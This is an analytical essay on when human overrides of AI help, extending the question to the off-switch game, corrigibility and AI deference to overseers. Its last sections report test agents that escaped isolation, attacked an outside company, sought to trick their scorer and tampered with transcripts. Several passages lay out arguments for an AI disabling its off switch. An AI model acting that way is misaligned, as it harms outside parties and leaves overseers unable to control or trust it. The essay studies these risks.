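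AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check, so some of the data could be wrong. The update also suggests that people and AI do better together when they handle different parts of a task. This is plausible because people then have fewer chances to replace a good answer, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

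Two recent experiments show how widely the results can vary. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people saw an AI's rating of whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, then gave their own. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers, who knew which accounts were lies, generated ratings that were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

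The researchers scored the ratings by how often a randomly chosen true account would get a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. The more accurate AI scored 0.90, and the people who saw its ratings scored 0.76. The earlier estimates of 140 net regressions per 1,000 judgements and at least one in seven right answers rejected are unreliable because they were calculated as if these scores were percentages of correct answers. The scores still show that people made the ratings worse. The less accurate AI scored 0.54 and the people who saw its ratings scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

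People departed furthest from the AI when it confidently called an account a lie. The rating scale may explain part of this, since people who see a rating at the very end can only move towards the middle. But the same was true of confident ratings of truthfulness, and people moved less from those. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* suggests that people assume others are honest and dislike accusing them of lying. Participants who thought they were better than the AI also departed from it more. The experiment had no group that judged without the AI, but earlier research found that people detect lies about as well as chance, so most participants had little basis for their confidence.

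Quiz players did much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems that other participants had built. On the collaborative questions, the players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and chose the team's final answer.

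| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The right AI teammate, whenever either was right | 77.6% |
| Any answer from the players or either AI | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The third row is an unusually demanding standard, because no real system can identify in advance which AI will be right on each question. The teams beat it. They also did slightly better than the fourth row, so they must sometimes have worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed at first. Players kept 98.0% of their own correct answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time when theirs was wrong.

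This result shows that people who are less accurate than an AI don't always make its answers worse. But the organisers wrote the questions to exploit known weaknesses of AI and to let the players and the AI make up for each other's gaps, so the players' knowledge was more useful than it would be in many jobs. Quiz answers may also be easier to recognise than to recall. A player who can't name a composer may be certain once she sees the name, but seeing the word "pneumonia" helps much less in deciding what an X-ray shows. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and a stronger system would leave the players fewer errors to correct.

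### When a combination can do better

The quiz teams and the lie detectors differed in how often the people were right when the AI was wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were correct. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, their definitions imply that a combination beats both parties only if

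- the person correctly overrules the AI more often than she wrongly overrules it, and
- the person correctly switches to the AI's answer more often than she wrongly switches to it.

The combination is better than the AI if the first condition is met, which is the break-even rule expressed in counts of cases instead of rates. Meeting the second condition makes the combination better than the person. The quiz players met both. Physicians in the 2024 trial may have failed to meet the first, but nobody recorded enough about their disagreements with GPT-4 to check.

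How often a person can correctly overrule the AI depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of cases. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means they are unrelated, both will be wrong in a share

0.1 × 0.2 + *ρ*√(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*

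| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the person wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 12% | 92% |

The last column assumes that when only the person or only the AI has the right answer, someone always picks it. At a correlation of about 0.67, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so overrides can't help.

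A person whose errors differ from the AI's can improve on its accuracy by overruling it, but she has to know when she is right. When the errors are unrelated, she and the AI disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and she is right in 8 of them. Suppose she insists on her answer only when she feels sure. If she feels sure in 6 of those 8 cases and in 4 of the 18 where the AI is right, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If she feels sure in 9 of the 18 instead, it falls to 87%. To improve accuracy, she must be more than 2.25 times (18/8) as likely to feel sure when she is right in a disagreement as when she is wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AI is right in 12 of the disagreements and she is right in 2, so she must be more than 6 times as likely.

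In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) generalise this reasoning to every rule that combines the two answers using only the answers and each party's confidence. They derive a limit on the correlation between the parties' errors, above which no such rule can beat the better party. Their explanation is that when errors are highly correlated, the two disagree mainly on cases where both are close to guessing, so their confidence is little help in choosing between them. Below the limit, the possible gain depends on how well each party's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

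Guo and colleagues tested their model on existing data in which people and AI models classified images. The predicted combined accuracy correlated closely with the actual accuracy (0.94 in the larger dataset, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Their simple formula for the limit applies only when both parties do little better than chance, so I would rely on the general result rather than any particular number. The result also doesn't cover discussions that produce new answers, which is how the quiz teams could do better than by always choosing the best of their initial answers.

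People and AI often make similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between these errors and reports that current models don't naturally meet them on several sets of forecasting questions. Prompting the models to make errors that offset people's had little effect.

Campagner and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call the "dominance trap". In seven clinical case studies, they found that people may correct the AI less when it is far more accurate than they are. Someone who has learned that the AI is nearly always right may reasonably stop looking for its mistakes, and so miss the few she could have corrected. But they also found that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, even when the person trusts the AI too much, as long as their errors differ enough.

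### Overlapping evidence and better AI

The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as new evidence even though it came largely from the image they had already read. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake for yes-or-no questions. In the model, the person and the AI each have some clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. "Correlation neglect" means combining the two verdicts as if the overlap were zero.

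This mistake can make a team less accurate when its AI improves. Suppose a person has ten equally good clues and weighs them equally, which is the best she can do. She then consults an AI that has only three of those clues. If she adds its verdict to her own, she counts those three clues twice and the other seven once. Her judgement becomes less accurate because it depends too heavily on the three. An AI with no clues would have done no harm because there would have been nothing to count twice.

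If the AI improves until it has all ten clues, the harm disappears. The person then counts every clue twice, which makes her overconfident but doesn't change which answer she favours. So a better AI lowers accuracy in this model only when the overlap is high and the AI is still weaker than the person.

The effect is small in a typical example. Suppose the person alone is right 76% of the time, 90% of the AI's clues overlap with hers, and she gives its verdict full weight. We calculate from Kong and colleagues' equations that the team's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, then returns to 76.0% when the AI reaches about 74%. Once the AI is more than about 77% accurate, it does better alone than with the person.

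Trusting the AI less reduces the harm from double counting, but it also makes less use of any new evidence the AI has. If a person trusts the AI fully, it can make her perform worse than she would alone only when the overlap is above 50%. If she gives its verdict half weight, the overlap must be above 75%. But an improving AI also overtakes the team sooner when she trusts it less. The best level of trust depends on the AI and the task, so a general instruction to trust AI more could help in some workplaces and hurt in others.

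Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from an experiment called ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, they reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o achieved alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, they reached 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% Llama achieved alone.

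Double counting seems to have done little harm here, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. The main problem was that workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, similar to the weight the radiologists gave their model. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker chose GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. In a simulation, always choosing the answer more likely to be right meant choosing GPT-4o's about 92% of the time, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

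With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and how often the AI got that question right, whereas the workers could also read the AI's reasoning. This is good evidence that people can sometimes judge a particular answer better than they could from its general reliability alone, at least when the AI is weak enough to make mistakes they can spot.

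The model doesn't fully explain the radiologists' results. It implies that help from an AI more accurate than the person will always improve the person's accuracy, yet the radiologists on average gained nothing from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. One reason may be that the main version of the model assumes both answers start out equally likely. Most chest findings are rare, so a radiologist who treats a prediction as new evidence can also count the rarity of the finding twice.

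### Feedback and learning

People can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether they or the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the original review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition that gave participants the right answer after each case.

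Combinations did somewhat better in the studies with feedback, though the difference could be chance. The difference was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers. In those studies, combinations did worse than the better party when there was no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and tended to do better when there was (*g* = 0.30), although the second estimate is uncertain and comes from only 24 comparisons. This may be why explanations made no difference on average in the original review. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people may need to see the outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

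None of the studies randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had recorded every decision. Participants learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful signs of when it was right.

The quiz tournaments also suggest that people can learn. Players initially knew nothing about the AI systems, but they saw how the systems performed and chose their teammates again before each round. When the two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, the share of cases in which players picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The questions changed from round to round, so learning may not explain all of this improvement. But Gor and colleagues found that teams also chose more accurate AI teammates, without being told how accurate the systems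 were.

Feedback doesn't always improve people's decisions. Lim and O'Connor's forecasters ignored a display that could show them that their changes were bad on average, but not which ones to give up. The car-parts merchants might have learned more from separate results for new and established products.

Many of the people in these cases would also struggle to get useful feedback. Sales planners could get it within a month if their software compared each edit with the final sales. But radiologists and bail judges would not see many of the outcomes they need, because their decisions affect which outcomes are observed (the selective labels problem).

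## What the evidence implies for an AI that defers because its overseers may know better

A risk score can't stop a judge from overruling it. A more capable AI agent might be able to prevent a correction, for example by disabling the means of shutting it down, so its designers need some reason to expect that it won't. The epistemic case for deference offers one:

1. The AI aims to do what is good for people, and is uncertain whether a planned action is good for them.
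2. Its overseers know things about this that it doesn't, so they are likelier to stop a bad action than a good one.
3. If they stop an action, that is evidence of an error, strong enough to outweigh the AI's own judgement that the action was good.
4. So the AI achieves its aim better by leaving its overseers able to stop it, and by complying when they do.

The cases cast most doubt on the claim that a correction is strong enough evidence to outweigh the AI's judgement. The bail judges and the car-parts merchants often had relevant information that the algorithms lacked, yet their overrides made results worse on average. A correction can raise the probability that the AI has made an error and still leave that probability below 50%.

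### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the argument into a game between one robot and one person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. It has a plan worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U* exactly. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Shutdown is worth 0 in either case.

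If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she allows good plans and stops bad ones. This holds even if the robot is almost sure that the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) replies that an AI might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn people's actual preferences.

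The result also depends on the person's choice being related to *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about *U* from her choice and would do at least as well by ignoring her.

An AI has reason to wait even if it knows exactly what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot could still lack some crucial fact and choose a course she knows to be disastrous. The merchants who knew about demand for new car parts had this kind of private information.

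### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1.

| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts without waiting | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.800 |
| Waits for someone who stops 40% of bad actions and 5% of good ones | 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.795 |
| Waits for someone who stops 40% of bad actions and 4% of good ones | 0.9 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.804 |
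| Waits for someone who never makes a mistake | 0.900 |

If the overseer stops a share *s* of bad actions and a share *f* of good ones, waiting changes the average value by 0.1*s* − 0.9*f*. The same formula applies to overrides, so waiting raises the average value only if *s*/*f* is above 9, the break-even ratio for a 90% accurate algorithm.

When the overseer who blocks 5% of good actions blocks an action, the probability that it was bad rises from 10% to 47%. Her decision is evidence of an error, but the action is still slightly more likely to be good than bad.

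The answer changes if bad actions do more harm than good ones do good. If a bad action is worth −5, acting without waiting is worth 0.4 and waiting for the same overseer is worth 0.555. The break-even ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. So an AI whose mistakes could be very serious has an epistemic reason to defer even to fairly poor overseers, as long as they catch the serious mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. They accept that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In their model, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the values of +1 and −1 above, she would be equally likely to err about good and bad actions, so the AI would do better by waiting only if she were right more than 90% of the time. Real overseers don't need to be that accurate, because they can leave most actions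 alone. But they may also make mistakes in important cases. The weaker bail judges were more likely than the others to release defendants about whom a pretrial officer had noted a serious concern.

Designers can strengthen the robot's reason to wait by making it less certain that its plans are good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will ask too often to be useful.

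*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an AI that learns people's preferences is guaranteed to shut down when an attentive person would want it to. One condition is that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed, which means *f* = 0 in the formula above. Real overseers are unlikely to achieve this.

### Orders and the preferences behind them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that gets an order from a person at each step and chooses whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, such as speed or cost, so it estimates this from her orders so far.

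They proved that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of her preferences as by obeying every order. Always obeying is optimal only if her orders are always the best ones. The less reliable her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying some of them, although it also takes longer to learn her preferences from unreliable orders. The robot resembles Goldberg's statistical model of a clinician, which applied the clinician's own priorities consistently.

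The result can reverse if the robot's model of its owner's preferences is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise, and its owner orders it to take a slower street that is no cheaper so that it will wake fewer people. Speed and cost can't explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and takes the faster street. In simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would with the correct model, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

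An AI should be careful about what it concludes from studies like those of bail judges and recruiters, because a good override will look like an error if the researchers' measure of success leaves out something the overseer is right to care about. An AI whose aims leave out the same thing would count many good overrides as errors and infer that its overseers fall below the break-even ratio. It would then seem to have strong evidence for ignoring them when it most needed correction.

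Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model, given only that order each time, would have chosen the same action. A model with the right features should nearly always choose the ordered action, so if the model often chooses a different one, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this helped robots that were missing features and eventually left the others no worse off.

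The test can also fail if the robot's picture of the world is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a robot that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one. It repeatedly watches a person choose the better action, records that it predicted her choices perfectly, and then always performs the worse one. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

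### Faulty aims and fully updated deference

Carey mainly objects that the epistemic case relies on the part of the AI that may be broken. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. In one robot in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign by mistake, and the robot values the disaster at +54. This robot will take the risky action whatever the person orders, and will ignore an instruction to shut down, because nothing she does can make it prefer the safe action. The chance that the robot is faulty and the case is disastrous is 5%, which gives an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain from all the other cases together.

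The theorems about deference don't apply here, because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about what people want. If the robot instead shuts down automatically whenever the person tells it to, she can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average value of 0.9. But the problem returns if a faulty robot can avoid situations where she can switch it off. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made working robots shut down too, and a carefully balanced one failed if avoiding the switch brought even a trivial benefit. He argues for a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and for giving the rest of the system no incentive to remove it.

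Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of "fully updated deference", is that uncertainty about what people want may not keep an AI deferential. If the AI treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want, it may do better to stay on, keep observing them, and act once it has learned more than to shut down. When it has learned everything it can, it learns nothing new from a correction and has no further epistemic reason to comply. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's designers.

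If the robot in the worked example learns to tell for itself which actions are good and takes only those, the average value is 0.9. If the overseer who blocks 4% of good actions still controls the switch, the value falls to 0.864. Waiting for her decision was worthwhile before the robot learned this, but now it can only lower the value. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

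If the AI has learned what people want, its independence may do no harm. Milli and colleagues consider it a good result that their robot eventually follows only the right orders. The danger is that an AI that learns in the wrong way will be just as confident. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

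Both objections seem right to me, and the evidence on overrides strengthens Yudkowsky's. The break-even ratio rises with the algorithm's accuracy, so an overseer whose skill stays the same will eventually fall below it. An AI that defers only because its overseers may know better will therefore have less reason to defer as it improves, or if it wrongly believes it has improved.

### Evidence and authority

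An AI can treat an overseer's correction as evidence, revise its estimate, and do whatever now seems best. Or it can yield the decision to her and stop even if it still thinks the action is good. When the overseer who blocks 5% of good actions stops one, the action is still 53% likely to be good, so an AI that treats her decision only as evidence would go ahead, while one that yields would stop. In the simple example, the two policies differ only when the overseer falls short of the break-even ratio, so the epistemic case can't justify yielding in those cases.

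Treating a person's view as evidence can improve an AI's answers even if she is often wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models listed possible diagnoses for each case, with or without a clinician's reasoning. On average, seeing her reasoning led the models to list the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when her own list included it, and 5.4 points less often when it didn't. At those averages, her input would help if her list included the right diagnosis in more than about a fifth of cases.

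Part of the 20.4-point gain probably came from copying, since the models had just read the answer. Adding a diagnosis to a list also does much less harm than giving up a correct decision. If a hospital let the clinician's diagnosis replace the model's, the clinician would have to meet the much stricter break-even standard.

The researchers also argued with the models about which diagnosis was right. GPT-4o dropped a wrong diagnosis for the right one in 100% of cases, but it also dropped the right one for a plausible wrong one in 97%, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 without extended reasoning made the first kind of switch in 86.4% of cases and the second in 45.7%. At its highest reasoning setting, the rates were 26.3% and 6.2%. It switched much less often at that setting but more selectively, since the ratio of the two rates rose from about 1.9 to 4.2. Lopez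 and colleagues call the rate of switching to the right answer "corrigibility". This is narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety, which covers accepting correction even when the AI thinks the overseer is wrong.

Some models seemed to respond to a clinician's authority more than to her reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 73.9% when she asserted it without reasons. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may have examined the reasons critically but accepted the bare assertion as expert judgement, though they didn't test this. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave way more often when the clinician gave reasons (45.7%) than when she didn't (16.5%).

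An AI that is influenced by its overseer's opinion also becomes less useful for checking it. In a sample from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, but in only 3% when it hadn't. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. An AI can avoid this by forming and reporting its own view first, and then, if it disagrees with her decision, saying so while complying. She still makes the final decision, and the disagreement may alert her to a mistake.

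### Deferring only in selected cases

An AI could defer only where correction is likely to help. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are good, and flags the 100 it is least sure about, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. An overseer who stops 40% of bad actions and 5% of good ones would stop 16 bad and 3 good actions among those flagged, a net gain of 13. Among the other 900, she would stop 24 bad and 42 good actions, a net loss of 18. Deferring on all 1,000 actions would therefore make the results worse, by a net 5 actions.

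This assumes that she judges the flagged actions as well as the rest, which she may not if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for her. The larger problem is that if the AI selects the cases, she can't correct the 60 bad actions it didn't flag. These are the errors it is most confident about, as when KataGo rated its rings of stones as safe. Carey's faulty robot, which values a disaster at +54, might flag nothing.

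People could instead choose the cases in advance. The car-parts retailer could have allowed overrides for new products and refused them for established ones. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such rules because it requires an AI to leave shutdown requests alone only in specified circumstances. Such a rule is safest if anyone can easily check whether those circumstances apply, as a merchant can by looking up when a part went on sale. If the rule exempts shutdown requests that are "clearly mistaken", an AI with faulty judgement will also misjudge which requests are exempt.

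### Deferring to better overseers

The differences between the bail judges showed that some overseers deserve more weight than others. But experience poorly predicted which judges or radiologists did well with an algorithm, so an institution would have to find good overseers by checking their results.

That is slow when an overseer is close to break-even. If she stops 40% of bad actions and 4% of good ones, about 53% of the actions she stops are bad. To distinguish this from 50% with a margin of two standard errors, an institution would need to check about 1,400 stopped actions, from about 19,000 decisions. It would also have to know what would have happened if she had allowed them. If 70% of the actions she stopped were bad, checking about 25 would be enough.

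*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases in which the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the AI may then have a reason to disable its off switch, because she might sensibly stop an action that the AI can see is good. Giving her more information, or the AI less, doesn't always make the AI more willing to defer.

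Language models can make some use of information about an overseer's reliability. When GPT-5, without extended reasoning, was given misleading reasoning from a clinician, it listed the right diagnosis in 65.1% of cases, down from 75.5%. Lopez and colleagues closed this gap by telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced, adding a statement that she was unsure, or both, and the model still benefited from good reasoning. This is a good way to weigh evidence, but it relies on people knowing when they are likely to be wrong. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who thought they were better than the AI departed from it more.

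Letting an AI decide whom to obey would also be risky. If it judged overseers by how often they agreed with it, it would end up with overseers who rarely corrected it.

### Reasons to defer that don't depend on accuracy

People may want an AI to defer because they can't verify its aims. In the worked example, if the robot's aims are right, deferring to the overseer who blocks 5% of good actions loses 0.005 per action. If its aims are so wrong that everything it does is bad, the same overseer prevents a loss of 0.4 per action by stopping 40% of them. Deferring is therefore better on average if the chance that its aims are this wrong is above about 1.2%. A designer could reasonably think the chance is higher than that even if the AI is sure its aims are right.

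The studies of overrides largely don't weaken the argument that an AI should defer in case its aims are wrong, because they show only that overrides make outcomes worse when the algorithm is pursuing roughly the right goal. If everything an AI does is bad, overseers can't block a good action, and any correction helps. But the argument still depends on overseers noticing that something is wrong. The closest test is the software fault in Allegheny County, where call workers caught many of the scores that were too low, but that was an accidental fault in the data rather than a system with the wrong aims. The argument also requires an AI with the wrong aims to defer, so its deference can't depend on its own estimate of whether the overseer is right.

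Accountability is a separate reason for an AI to defer. If a doctor has to answer for a patient's treatment, it seems unfair to deny her the power to change it. Evidence that her overrides lower accuracy shows how this arrangement can harm patients, but it doesn't refute the argument about fairness. The evidence may also support making the hospital that chose the AI answer for the AI's decisions instead.

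Legitimate authority is the reason for deferring that depends least on accuracy. A competent adult can refuse an operation even if her doctor is right that it would help her, and her right to refuse doesn't depend on how well patients predict the results of operations. Similarly, a court's power to decide on bail comes from the law. A legislature could use the evidence to narrow that power, but a risk tool doesn't gain it by predicting better than the judge. An AI that defers for this reason has to defer to the people entitled to make the decision, within the limits of what they are entitled to decide. That excludes the toddler in the car and a thief who has stolen an administrator's password, however good the thief's judgement is.

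## Features of these domains that may not hold when people oversee AI

A bail judge or radiologist checks one kind of output from a program that produces nothing else. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and sending someone the results. Its overseer may have to approve some steps, watch others and stop the agent if it goes wrong. Writers on AI disagree about how far the evidence from courts and hospitals applies to overseeing agents.

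The user-experience blog UX Tigers uses chess to argue that human input makes a stronger AI worse. It claims that the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament always played the computer's move, but the players described overriding their engines in the final. Xu and colleagues offer better evidence. They tested whether combining human and AI judgements could be a basis for overseeing advanced AI, using a rule that chose between the two by confidence. The rule improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule could have added at most 8.9 points.

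By contrast, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with human involvement than on their own. It also describes current agents as having substantial deficiencies, which may explain why human involvement helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tend to outperform either alone when the person is the better of the two, so these gains could shrink as agents improve. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

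How far the older findings apply depends partly on six features that most of the earlier cases had and AI oversight may lack. It also depends on whether overseers have enough time, understanding and feedback to judge an agent's work.

### An outside measure of accuracy

In the study of sales forecasts, researchers could compare the software's forecast and the planner's edited version with what customers actually bought. The sales figures came from neither the software nor the planner, so researchers could tell when an edit had made the forecast less accurate.

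Medical studies often judge accuracy against a less independent standard. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with and without an AI's help. Both the AI alone and the people it helped did better than unaided experts when scored against the clinical standard used to train the AI. But experts at different institutions often disagree about these disruptions, so some of the AI's advantage could come from having learned one set of conventions. The researchers also built a second standard from the combined markings of several experts.

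Many of the tasks people give to AI agents have no measured outcome, such as a sales figure, to check the work against. If an agent redesigns a database or writes a risk assessment, somebody has to judge the result, and they may use another AI to do it. An AI judge that shares the agent's blind spots will rate the agent too highly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case argued that certain Google DeepMind models were not capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of their own. The review warns that if AI systems help write the code, monitors and evaluators that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard.

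Without an outside measure of accuracy, nobody can be confident that the AI is more accurate than its overseer, which weakens the argument for ignoring her. But nobody can be confident that her corrections help, either. The reviewers criticise DeepMind for asserting, without demonstrating, that its oversight of its internal AI systems would work at least as well as its oversight of employees.

### A fixed and shared goal

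The researchers judged both the stocking tool and the merchants by profit, which was what the car-parts retailer wanted. A merchant who thought a part would sell could be wrong. But an agent's user may not have said everything she wants, and may change her mind as she sees the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* lists this as a reason for oversight besides fixing errors, because oversight lets people add their preferences and context and adjust to changing requirements.

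Suppose an agent planning a holiday is 90% sure, from the user's past trips, that she would prefer the mountains to the coast, but she says she wants the coast. If she decides what counts as the right answer, she can hardly ever reject a right one. The share of right outputs she overrides, *f*, is then close to zero, so she clears the break-even ratio however accurate the agent is. If she instead says that the coast road is quicker, she is making an ordinary prediction, and the agent's map is probably better evidence than her opinion.

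People sometimes misjudge what they will enjoy, so *f* won't be exactly zero even on questions of preference. Most instructions also mix preferences with predictions. The override studies apply to the predictions, but they are a poor reason for an AI to discount what people say they want.

Questions about what an AI is allowed to do resemble questions of preference, because the answer depends on the people with the authority to give permission. An incident in July 2026 shows that a capable AI can get this wrong without any failure of skill. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises and had instructed each one to attack a practice target using one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

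In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that most of the agents wanted information about the program that scored the exercises so they could trick it. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

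The agents understood the limits. The investigators checked at most a few dozen transcripts for this, and found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice target. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had done so.

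A bail score can't exceed its authority in this way, so the judge only had to worry about its accuracy. In the hacking exercises, a person who stopped an agent from leaving its permitted target might have lowered its score, and a study that measured only the score would have counted that as a bad override. Greater skill may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which concerns limited internal use of another long-running model, reports that earlier models stopped when they met a technical barrier, while the newer one often kept looking for ways around it.

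The July incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. For the rest, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking.

### An algorithm with no stake in the result

An AI agent's overseer often relies on records that the agent helped to produce. The chest X-ray model, by contrast, gave the same prediction whoever was going to read it and couldn't alter the image, which the radiologist could examine herself. Call workers in Allegheny County likewise caught faulty risk scores by consulting records that the scoring software did not control.

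Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts they had were clearly interested in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% succeeded in places, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler tampering. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people, but a false transcript also misleads people who read it.

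If an AI hides some of its bad actions, a competent overseer can fall below the break-even ratio. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its overseer stops 40% of the bad actions she can see and 4% of the good ones. The ratio of those two rates is 10, just above the 9 she needs. If the AI hides a quarter of its bad actions, she stops only 30% of all bad actions, and her true ratio falls to 7.5. When she checks her own record, she will still calculate a ratio of 10, because the hidden actions aren't in it.

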